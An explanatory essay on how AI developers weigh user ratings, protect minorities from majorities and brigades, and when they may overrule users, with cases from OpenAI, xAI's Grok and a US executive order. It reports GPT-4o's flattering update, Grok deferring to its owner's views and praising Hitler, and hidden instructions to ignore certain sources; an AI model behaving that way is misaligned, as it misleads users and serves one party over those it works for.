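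The simplest protection is to keep some matters out of the vote. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag. The families who sued were Jehovah's Witnesses, a small religious group with little hope of winning an election on the issue. The Court said that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections."

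For an assistant, such limits might forbid it to demean people for their disability or religion, reveal private facts about them, or hide a serious medical risk. The company would remove answers that broke a limit before comparing the rest, so an answer that mocks deaf people would be excluded no matter how many users would enjoy it. Removing harmful answers is safer than lowering their scores, because a large enough gain in approval can outweigh the penalty. In Meta's experiment with hearts, for example, safety was only one of several weighted scores.

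Fixed limits also resist brigading. One person is entitled to the protection as much as a million are, so nobody gains by inventing supporters.

The main objection is that people disagree about rights too. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that courts also settle such disagreements by majority vote, but with a few judges voting instead of the citizens. The objection is stronger when a company decides, because nobody elected its managers. Rights also provide only a minimum. An assistant could treat deaf people politely, state every fact correctly and still recommend cochlear implants to every parent of a deaf child, and it isn't obvious that this would violate anyone's rights.

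### Training for the worst-off group

Another remedy changes the goal of training. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed choosing the model that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

best model = the model with the highest value of min over groups g of (average score from group g − penalty for drifting from the original model)

The developer sorts raters into groups by their choices, alternating between guessing which raters belong together and fitting a reward model to each group. It then trains the assistant to raise the result for the lowest-scoring group. The next table gives invented scores for two answers.

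| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Large group, 96% of users | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Small group, 4% of users | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average across users | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Lowest group score | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Ordinary averaging picks A, while the worst-off rule picks B. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method improved results for minority groups by more than 33% without harming the majority. They used GPT-2 and a model with seven billion parameters, both now very dated. In the GPT-2 test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, so the test provides little evidence about groups that want opposite things.

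Later work removed the need for separate reward models. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues introduced *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, which trains the assistant directly on people's choices and gives more weight to whichever groups the assistant is currently serving badly. This reduces the computation needed for training but still requires knowing the groups.

Critics of worst-off rules point out that they can require huge sacrifices for tiny gains. Under such a rule, an answer that gives all 100 people a benefit of 1.1 beats one that gives 99 people 9 and one person 1. A company can reduce this problem by multiplying people's benefits together instead of looking only at the lowest. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but for one person from each half, the product is 4 under the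 first answer and 3 under the second, so multiplying favors the even result.

Either approach needs information that ordinary ratings may not contain. Suppose each person compares two answers once, and each answer wins half the time. Everyone might be indifferent, or half might love one answer and half the other. One comparison per person can't tell these cases apart, but two can, under fairly mild assumptions. People with firm opinions will tend to choose the same kind of answer both times, while indifferent people will switch about half the time. So a company that wants to protect minorities has to know which judgements came from the same person, and removing that link for privacy makes the task harder.

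### Matching the spread of opinion

A developer can try to make the model's answers as varied as people's opinions, instead of helping the group that does worst. In the method that Yao and colleagues propose, the model first picks an opinion, such as "very bad", and then writes a reply that expresses it. One part of the training makes the model pick each opinion in proportion to how common it is. The other teaches it to write suitable text for the opinion it has picked, so people who disagree no longer pull the same answer in opposite directions.

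The experiments used dialogues built from survey answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and film reviews by Amazon customers. Ordinary preference training moved the models further from the real spread of opinion, while the new method moved them closer. The larger of the two models had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how much it would change today's assistants.

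Pairwise calibration, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, reaches a similar result without listing the opinions in advance. The developer fits a small set of reward models so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, three of five reward models might score A higher and two might score B higher. The developer can then train a version of the assistant on each model, and two of the five versions still give B however hard they are trained.

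The developer must decide how to use the different versions. It could pick one at random for each conversation, but that is a poor way to give medical advice. It could let users choose a version, but it would still have to set a default. It could also show several views in one answer, as the balanced answer about implants already does. This seems the best choice when people need to know that others disagree.

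Matching opinion is a poor goal where some opinions are false. If 20% of people believe a medical myth, a well-matched model would repeat it in a fifth of its answers on the subject. Matching also does little for very small groups. If the model reflected deaf users' opinions in proportion to their 4% share of the panel, 24 out of 25 parents might never encounter them.

### A stronger voice for those most affected

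A company can also give extra weight to the people an answer is about. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, applied this idea to offensive language. Their system predicts which group a text might harm and how members of that group would rate it. This matters because the group may have few members among the raters. For instance, Black raters are under-represented in typical pools.

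A related technique, Jury Learning, lets a developer specify who should sit on a simulated jury and then predicts its verdict. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on how people label data, presents this as an alternative to majority voting, which it says typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Developers can change the jury and see how the verdict changes, which helps them find disputes but also lets them keep adjusting the jury until the verdict suits them. The jurors' opinions are also predicted, so nobody in the group has actually given one.

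Extra weight for affected people is easier to justify when the company uses ratings as evidence, since deaf people may notice an insult that hearing raters miss. In a vote, someone has to decide how much more an affected person's wishes should count, and no formula provides the number. Doubling the weight of the panel's 40 deaf members would barely change the result, but multiplying it by 20 would reverse it.

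### When a minority looks like a brigade

All these protections rely on recognising a minority. In a company's records, 50 deaf users who dislike an answer may look much like 50 accounts run by a lobbyist. Both groups are small, agree among themselves and differ from everyone else. Defences against manipulation often remove data from groups with those features.

The problem is well known in federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a model together by sending updates instead of raw data. Some defences discard updates that differ greatly from the rest, in case an attacker sent them. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, notes that these defences assume that contributors have similar data and are unsuitable when the data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), which analyses one such defence, warns that filtering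 outliers may discard minority perspectives and calls the conflict between inclusivity and robustness a fundamental trade-off.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this problem with human ratings. Only two of the 22 datasets they examined kept the ratings of known spammers, people who had answered carelessly or dishonestly. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated the safety of conversations. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. They tested three common filters that assess people only by their answers.

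Most raters were genuine, so a company that removed nobody would have classified about 85% of raters correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second. No filter beat that in the second dataset. Two did in the first, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they worked best when they removed 2% to 4%. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average answer moved further from the genuine raters' average. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

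Most spammers' answers looked like everybody else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters were better at catching random clicking. Someone who always picks the most popular answer can therefore look more reliable than a careful person with unusual opinions. The findings come from two datasets, and other people's judgements about who was a spammer may have been wrong. They also concern anyone who disagrees with most raters, not a particular minority. Still, they are a strong reason not to treat disagreement as proof of bad faith.

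Researchers don't always know how much of the disagreement they remove is error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the 321,600 human comparisons in the HH-RLHF collection are noise. It also acknowledges that such judgements are subjective, so some of the 125,334 comparisons it counts as noise may reflect different preferences rather than mistakes.

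Knowing which group each rater belongs to can help recover a minority's opinions. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority that saw some items differently. Each of 500 items received five ratings. As the groups disagreed about more items, standard methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinion while remaining accurate about the majority's. Their own method, which estimates a separate answer for each group and how often each person rates carelessly, recovered most of the minority's opinions. The correlation between its estimates of raters' reliability and their true reliability was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard method.

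The method needed many more ratings per item when the minority was small. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy. At 10%, the method needed more than 15. Both figures amount to about one and a half minority ratings per item, so a group of 4%, like the deaf members of the invented panel, might need at least about 38 ratings per item. With real data, the method improved predictions of what different groups considered polite, but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

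The simulation's careless raters answered at random and never lied about their group. Members of a brigade would instead agree with one another and claim to belong to the minority, so the method could count their opinion as the minority's.

Worst-off training is even easier to exploit because it ignores a group's size. In the earlier table, B won because the small group gave A only 0.2. Suppose someone creates 50 accounts that score A at 0.3 and B at 0. If the developer's software treats them as a third group, B's lowest score falls to 0, below A's 0.2, and A wins. The person who created the accounts has overruled the minority that the method was protecting, just by reporting a lower score than the minority's.

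So a company shouldn't decide who counts as a protected minority by looking for clusters in open ratings. It can recruit members of a minority itself, with help from several organisations that know the group, and compare their answers with the ratings people volunteered. However, some people won't want an AI company to record that they are deaf or gay. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, warn that modelling individual raters can threaten their anonymity when there are few of them. They add that a developer could misuse the same technique to find the people who disagree most with the majority and give them less weight.

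### What a group asks for

If a company can't always tell who is behind a set of ratings, perhaps it can judge what the raters are asking for instead. A minority in need of protection would ask for fair treatment of its own members, while a group trying to capture the model would ask for control over how the model treats others.

Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States wanted their own children excused from saluting the flag and left other children free to salute it. In the decades before the Civil War, the American politician John C. Calhoun feared that the slaveholding South would become a permanent minority, and he proposed letting each major interest in the country veto laws that affected it. Slaveholders were at risk of being outvoted, but they wanted the veto to keep control of other people. A company that looked only at who was losing votes would have protected the slaveholders too.

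Judging the request also gives people less reason to pose as a minority. If a brigade pretends to be deaf and asks the assistant not to insult deaf people, it gets only what deaf users would have wanted anyway. Its members benefit from pretending only if the company gives that minority a say over other people's answers. So a company can grant requests for fair treatment without much checking, but should verify who is asking before it gives a group extra votes or a veto.

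Groups can describe control over others as fair treatment. A religious group might say that its members can feel respected only if the assistant never tells anyone a joke about their prophet, but granting this request would limit what everyone else can read. The company can assess such requests by asking whose answers would change and what those people would lose. This test counts against the religious group's request, but also against some reasonable ones. For example, a minority may be right to want schoolchildren to learn about a massacre of its ancestors, even though this would change what other people hear.

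The test also works only if the company asks people what they want, since a thumbs-down contains no request. Even then, the test is better at ruling out abuses than at settling disputes between two groups that affect each other.

### The 40 deaf panellists

In the invented case, 30 of the panel's 40 deaf members, or 75%, oppose making the assistant recommend implants. The usual 95% margin of error is:

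1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.13

So opposition among the assistant's deaf users is probably between 62% and 88%, or between 60% and 86% by a formula better suited to small samples. Chance is unlikely to explain the majority, because if deaf users were evenly split, a random sample of 40 would include 30 or more opponents only about once in 900 samples. Among the 960 hearing members, about 36% oppose the change. That is 39 points lower than among deaf members, a gap too large to dismiss given its margin of error of about 14 points.

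The company can therefore conclude that most of its deaf users object, but it can't treat 75% as exact. To reduce the margin to five points, it would need about 290 deaf participants. The estimate is even less precise for people who received implants as children, whose experience matters most. If they made up ten of the 40 participants and six of them objected, the margin for that group would be about 30 points, so the company would know very little about the group's views. The assistant's deaf users also don't represent all deaf people. Many of these users may have lost their hearing late in life and never learned to sign.

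Because the company drew the panel at random, a campaign couldn't have chosen who was on it. Some members may still have falsely said they were deaf, but it would take a lot of them to reverse the finding. If five of the 30 opponents had lied, 25 of the remaining 35 deaf members, or 71%, would still object.

The company could give the deaf members extra weight, but the result would depend on how much. Ten of them support the change and 30 oppose it, while 610 hearing members support it and 350 oppose it. If each deaf member counts w times, the two sides are equal when:

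10w + 610 = 30w + 350, so w = 13

The recommendation wins at any weight below 13. At 13, deaf members would have about 35% of the total vote. The company might be able to defend that share, but not on the basis of 40 people, and not if it chose the weight after seeing the result.

Judging by what each side asks for doesn't settle the dispute either, because people on both sides may want to influence other families. But some of the 30 may object because a recommendation would present deafness as a defect, which is a complaint about how the assistant treats them. The panel recorded only votes, so the company should ask the 30 for their reasons.

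The company should also avoid training on the panel's split as though it were a single score. If the model started out equally likely to give the recommendation or not, training on a 62% majority would produce it in about 92% of answers at a strength of 5 and 99% at a strength of 10. If the company does adopt the recommendation, it can require every answer to state the risks of surgery accurately, mention sign language and explain why many Deaf people object, so that parents still hear the outvoted view.

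## When the developer may overrule users

The company could require every answer to state the risks of surgery and mention sign language, which would limit what the panel's 62% majority can obtain. It could also refuse to recommend implants at all. Either decision would override users, but the refusal would take more from the majority and so needs a better reason.

### Four kinds of override

When a company refuses a change, users keep the existing behaviour. They don't get what they wanted, but they can collect better evidence and ask again.

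A company can also set limits before users make requests, for example by ruling that its assistant will never reveal a private person's home address. The company doesn't yet know who will run into the limit, so it can't easily use the limit to target a group it dislikes. However, the limit may block a good request that nobody foresaw.

Reversing a change does more damage, because people may have come to rely on the new behaviour, but it can also be urgent. If OpenAI had consulted its users before withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the flattery might have continued for weeks.

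Substitution, where managers or an owner rewrite the model's behaviour to express their own values whatever users have said, is the hardest kind of override to justify. Its boundary isn't sharp, because every default starts as the developer's choice. If a company spends ten years refusing every user request, its model also ends up expressing only the company's values.

Companies can defend overriding users on grounds of safety, other people's rights, defects in the input, law or commercial choice. How much each ground can justify depends on what the input was for.

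| Ground | Can it defeat evidence that an answer is wrong? | Can it defeat a vote on a default? | Can it defeat a demand from customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Rarely: danger may justify leaving a fact out, but not denying it | Yes, if the harm is serious and likely | Yes |
| Rights of others | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, if the majority would take something from people who have a right to it | Yes |
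| Defects in the input | Yes, in proportion to the defect | Yes, if the defect could have changed the result | No, because the customers can still leave |
| Law | No, though it may restrict what the company can publish | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial choice | No | Only if the company never promised to follow the result | Yes |

The developer should also override only the user input that its reason for overriding applies to. If 1,200 accounts may be fake, the developer has a reason to leave out their ratings, but that is no reason to ignore a random panel that those accounts couldn't join.

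Law is an awkward ground for overruling users because governments sometimes pass laws for bad reasons. A company may have to obey or leave the country, but it can usually tell users that the law has changed the system's answers. In its rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI promises more openness when it adapts ChatGPT significantly, including because of local laws. It also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is candid, and it gives users reason to ask whether a change the company calls risky would endanger people or only the company's reputation.

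### What OpenAI did with its panel's proposals

In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI asked the public for its views and then rejected some of them. Earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, had already led to some changes in the rules, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). About a third of the later project's participants lived in the United States. All had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

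The participants never read the Model Spec. They ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about them. For each prompt, the researchers generated three answers representing different realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking, a newer model, applied the Spec to the same answers. Agreement between the model and the participants was about 80%, and it was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity.

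So the 80% measures how often people's choices matched one model's reading of OpenAI's rules, not how many people endorsed those rules. OpenAI acknowledged that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, that another model might rank the answers differently, and that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its reading. That training may have pushed the model towards the participants' choices for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

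The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher sometimes picked up on concerns that the automated method missed, inferring in one conversation that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent.

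The proposals then went to internal review. OpenAI separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended but its wording was unclear, from changes of principle. It also said that it would be less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in its hierarchy of instructions. In the October 2025 edition, that hierarchy has five levels:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
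2. System rules, which only OpenAI can vary, for example by a user's age.
3. Developer instructions, from businesses that build products on the model.
4. User instructions, together with defaults that people can change by asking.
5. Guidelines, such as tone, which the model can adjust from context.

The public therefore had a better chance of changing rules that people could already change for themselves than rules that nobody could opt out of. This can reasonably be defended because many of the highest rules protect people outside the conversation, and a poll of 1,000 shouldn't be enough to relax a ban on helping with weapons. But people who can't opt out of a rule have the strongest reason to want a say in it. A company could meet both concerns by requiring stronger public support and more expert review for changes to the highest rules, and by saying in advance how much would be enough.

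One of the participants' adopted proposals concerned political writing. The Spec already allowed general persuasive content, such as a speech for a candidate. The new wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) compares with the old, clarifies that this includes content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign. The October edition includes this clarification, which corrects OpenAI's drafting more than its policy.

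OpenAI did not adopt two more ambitious proposals. Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular people or groups, and a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting, and deferred erotica until it had done more research and product work.

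The refusal on political targeting rests partly on the rights of the voters who would receive the messages, who were not specially represented on the panel. OpenAI also pointed to a flaw in its method, which had participants judge each prompt separately and didn't ask them to consider wider effects such as mass targeting.

But the company had weakened its own evidence. In April 2025, four months before it published the panel's results, it said it would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Fortune, 2025). It planned instead to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Those measures may catch some campaigns, but a company that overrules the public because of a risk should keep measuring that risk.

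The rule also restricts honest users. In one example from the October edition, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is leaning towards a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for the rival, but it shouldn't tailor the persuasion to him. If it did, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI therefore overrules the father on a request he makes only for himself, to protect people whom others might impersonate.

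### OpenAI's doubts about its own process

OpenAI listed legitimacy among the project's limits. It worried that a process with many automated steps might not be legitimate enough because those steps are hard to interpret. It also noted that the sample was small compared with the world's population and that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback.

More interpretable software wouldn't solve a larger problem, which is that OpenAI makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's account, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can comment but has no vote. OpenAI announced its refusals and gave reasons, which is more than most consultations on AI have offered, but participants who found the reasons poor could not appeal to anyone outside the company.

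The company later released the criteria that participants had written and rated for 986 prompts, about 15,000 in all, in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Critics can now compare what people asked for with what the Spec requires. The researchers warn that some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom, so a model that satisfied more of them wouldn't always be better.

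They also published a short version that reduces an average of about 15 criteria per prompt to at most four compatible ones. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted relevant Islamic context. The short version contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of the panel's dominant views. Anyone checking an override therefore needs the full record, because a summary may omit the views of the people the company overruled.

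### What became of the two refused proposals

The proposal to allow erotica nearly succeeded. On 15 October 2025, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults generate erotica, due to launch in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. The Model Spec published twelve days later still barred the model from writing erotica in most contexts, although OpenAI wrote in it that the company was exploring how to allow it. Some executives and investors were uneasy about the plan.

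In March 2026, OpenAI put its plans for an erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, describes growing concern about risks to society and to the company's reputation. According to Android Authority, OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Thubron gives a different reason, that the company was refocusing on other products. In September 2026, OpenAI still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted requests for adult content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

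These reasons can all be true, but they lead to different next steps. If the obstacle is safety, OpenAI should be able to say what finding would remove it. If the company has decided to spend its money elsewhere, no study will change the result, and users who want the feature would do better to look for another product. OpenAI was free to make that commercial choice, since it never promised to follow the panel, but it should still tell people which decision it has made so they know whether to wait for more research.

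Political tailoring has made less progress. The October 2025 edition prohibits it at the root level, the highest in the hierarchy, though OpenAI added that it was looking for ways to allow more political content. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the ban probably remains, although a general comparison can't confirm that a particular clause was kept.

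OpenAI also removed most detailed instructions on style from the 2026 edition. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's argument that style should suit each user, as judged from the user's comments and context. OpenAI still writes the document and sets the limits within which businesses and users direct the model. In effect, it has given up some control over how answers sound but still controls what the model refuses.

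### Grok and its owner

A developer that refuses a panel's proposal leaves the model roughly as it was. Elon Musk's company xAI went further in 2025 by repeatedly changing Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X, in ways that matched Musk's opinions.

In February, users found that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with references to "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had helped to publicise. xAI said somebody had modified the instructions without authorisation and against its policies. It promised to publish them from then on and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

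In June, Musk said he wanted to use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain the model on the result. He asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. Real people answered, and Musk made the appeal openly. But his followers are not a representative sample of Grok's users, and many people would have a reason to send what he had signalled he wanted. If xAI trained Grok on such replies as though they represented its users' views, Musk himself would have organised the brigading. xAI did not publish a list of which replies, if any, it used.

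Early in July, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said the fault lay in an update to the software around the model, not in the model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo posts by X users, including extremist ones. Later that month, people noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering disputed questions. xAI said the model had looked for its maker's views because it had none of its own, and changed the instructions again.

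The New York Times measured the drift in September 2025 by putting 41 political questions, written by the opinion researchers NORC, to versions of Grok with different published instructions. Between May and July, the answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. So the owner didn't get everything he wanted, and the test can't show which shifts he intended and which were side effects of changing a few sentences.

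An episode in July makes the intention clearer. A user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, which Musk has long warned about.

Correcting a bias is a legitimate aim, and defects in the input are a proper reason to change a model. Musk's defenders can say that many chatbots lean left. But a correction needs a standard that would also catch errors in the other direction, such as a balanced set of questions chosen before anyone has seen the answers. The question of what most threatens a civilisation is largely one of values, and Musk's dislike of Grok's answer didn't show that it was defective. Because xAI presented Grok as a truth-seeking assistant for everyone, lasting changes of this kind would be capture by its owner.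 The individual accidents are weaker evidence of capture, since xAI reversed several of them.

### The US order on "woke AI"

A government that is a large customer can also steer a shared model. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that its developer shouldn't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

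The order applies only to federal purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to carry it out. Agencies had to write the principles into new contracts and update their buying procedures by 11 March 2026. They also had to collect basic documents from suppliers, such as acceptable use policies.

A government may reasonably refuse to pay for a model that spreads propaganda, and both principles sound fair, but it is hard to decide what counts as ideology. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, which is itself a political judgement. An agency that applied the principles evenly would have to object just as strongly to a model that promoted the administration's opinions.

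The danger for users outside government is that a supplier may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a second version for agencies. The order doesn't require this, but if a company did it, a private user in Brazil would receive answers adjusted to suit a contract in Washington and might never learn why. The company should say publicly when a buyer's conditions have altered the default, because users can't otherwise tell whether a change was made to fix a mistake or to satisfy the buyer.

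### Process, accountability and transparency

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 offers a way to compare these cases. It sets out how the company wants the model to behave, and part of it concerns people who try to gain or use power illegitimately. That part lists three considerations. The first is process, or whether people use methods widely recognised as fair rather than fraud, coercion and deception. The second is accountability, or whether elections, courts, the press or other checks can still restrain the power and undo what was done with it. The third is transparency, as opposed to concealment and misdirection. Anthropic wrote about power in general, so applying these considerations to a developer that overrules its users goes beyond the document.

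OpenAI's refusals do well on transparency and moderately on process, but worse on accountability, because the staff who approve the rules also decide whether objections to them succeed. xAI's changes did badly on transparency until users exposed them, though reporters could later use the published instructions to run their tests. The executive order is public, and courts and voters can restrain the president who signed it, but people abroad who use the same models cannot vote in American elections.

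Anthropic's document raises the same problem. The company wrote it without asking users to approve it, although its earlier experiment with a public constitution showed that it could consult them. The document does say that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This limit is useful, but Anthropic trains the model that has to follow it, so outsiders would need some way to check that it does.

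OpenAI similarly promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, and says it aims to optimise answers for users' benefit instead of revenue. Such promises matter most if someone independent can inspect the instructions, because a company that broke one would have good reason not to disclose it.

### Who should have the last word

Some people think the developer may decide how its model behaves, as the maker of any other product may. A newspaper's owner chooses its editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. On this view OpenAI needed nobody's permission to shelve adult mode, which seems right, since the adults it disappointed had never had the feature. Somebody also has to be responsible when a model does harm, and it is hard to hold a company responsible for decisions it wasn't allowed to make.

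The comparison with a newspaper is weaker when users can't see what has changed. Readers of a newspaper all see the same front page, while each Grok user sees only their own answers. The changes of May 2025 were easy to spot because the replies were absurd, but a subtle shift on immigration or taxes might have gone unnoticed for months. Users' freedom to leave also doesn't help people who never chose the product, such as a voter who receives a manipulative message. Even an ordinary manufacturer isn't allowed to misdescribe what it sells.

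Others argue that a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users exercises public power and therefore needs public authority. A legislature could decide how far AI may tailor political messages, so that OpenAI couldn't set or change the rule on its own. Courts could protect people the majority disliked. This argument is strongest on elections, privacy and discrimination, where countries already have laws and institutions.

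The executive order shows the risk, because it comes from an elected government and still lets one side of a political dispute describe the other's views as bias. A defender of public authority can reply that the remedy is to give the decision to an independent regulator, like those that oversee broadcasting in many countries, rather than to a president. That would help within one country, but it wouldn't settle which country's regulator should decide what the same model tells users elsewhere. Also, no regulator could have withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

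On a third view, the developer may override users if it announces the override, gives reasons, keeps a record and lets people challenge the decision. A company can adopt this approach immediately, and it fits the pace of the industry. In an emergency, the company can act first and explain within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It can also explain how it treats suspicious accounts without publishing the exact signs it uses to detect them.

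Procedure alone isn't enough, though. Musk could have announced each change to Grok, explained that he found the old answers foolish, recorded the new instructions and rejected every complaint, and he would still have captured the system. The right of challenge is meaningless unless somebody who doesn't report to the product's managers hears the complaint and can send the decision back.

With that addition, the third view is the best general rule, but it needn't govern everything. Companies can decide on features and house style as they would for other products. Where an override affects elections or people's legal rights, companies should follow public law, and seek outside review if the law doesn't cover the case or serves the government in power. A medical default falls between these two kinds of decision, since it can change a child's life without breaking any law.

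### The decision on implants

In the invented case, the company should refuse for now to make the recommendation the default. It should keep the balanced answer but revise it at once to explain that a child's age affects how much an implant can help and to urge parents to see a specialist early.

The company's main ground for refusing the change is that the input was flawed, because the panel included too few deaf people and probably too few parents of deaf children. Its second ground is the children's interests. The company shouldn't say that it refused because the campaign was organised or some accounts may be fake, since the panel had no connection with those accounts and a majority of its members still supported the change.

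A member of that majority could fairly object that companies always find defects in results they dislike. Keeping the present answer is also a choice, and nobody voted for it. The company can meet this objection only by committing itself in advance. It should publish a date, perhaps three months away, by which it will consult about 400 parents who have recently faced the decision and about 400 deaf adults with and without implants, and it should state beforehand how it will use their answers. Each sample would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

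Waiting has a downside for families, because a later operation may help less. But an answer that recommends early referral would let parents hear about implants from a specialist in the meantime. If the company recommended surgery now and later found it was wrong, some families would already have acted on the advice.

Several findings would change the decision:

- If most of the parents wanted a recommendation, and most of the deaf adults would have wanted their own parents to hear one, the company should adopt it, with the risks and the case for sign language stated in every answer.
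- If the two groups disagreed, the company should look at their reasons. Deaf adults who say that such a recommendation harmed them as children are speaking for the child. An objection based only on the number of future signers shouldn't decide what parents hear.
- If good studies showed that families who read the balanced answer missed treatment they would have chosen, even with the advice on early referral, the company should change the answer without waiting for a vote.
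- If a health regulator ruled on what such an assistant may recommend, the company would have to follow the rule and tell users that it was doing so.

If the company had promised that the panel's majority would decide, it could not now object that the panel had too few parents, because it knew that when it made the promise. To overrule the majority, it would have to show that the recommendation was likely to cause serious harm or violate somebody's rights, and the panel's figures alone don't show either.

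The company should send its reasons to both the parents' forum and Deaf organisations, and let either group appeal to a reviewer both have accepted. It should apply the same rules to itself. If its chief executive were convinced that every deaf child should have an implant, or convinced of the opposite, that conviction would count as one person's argument.
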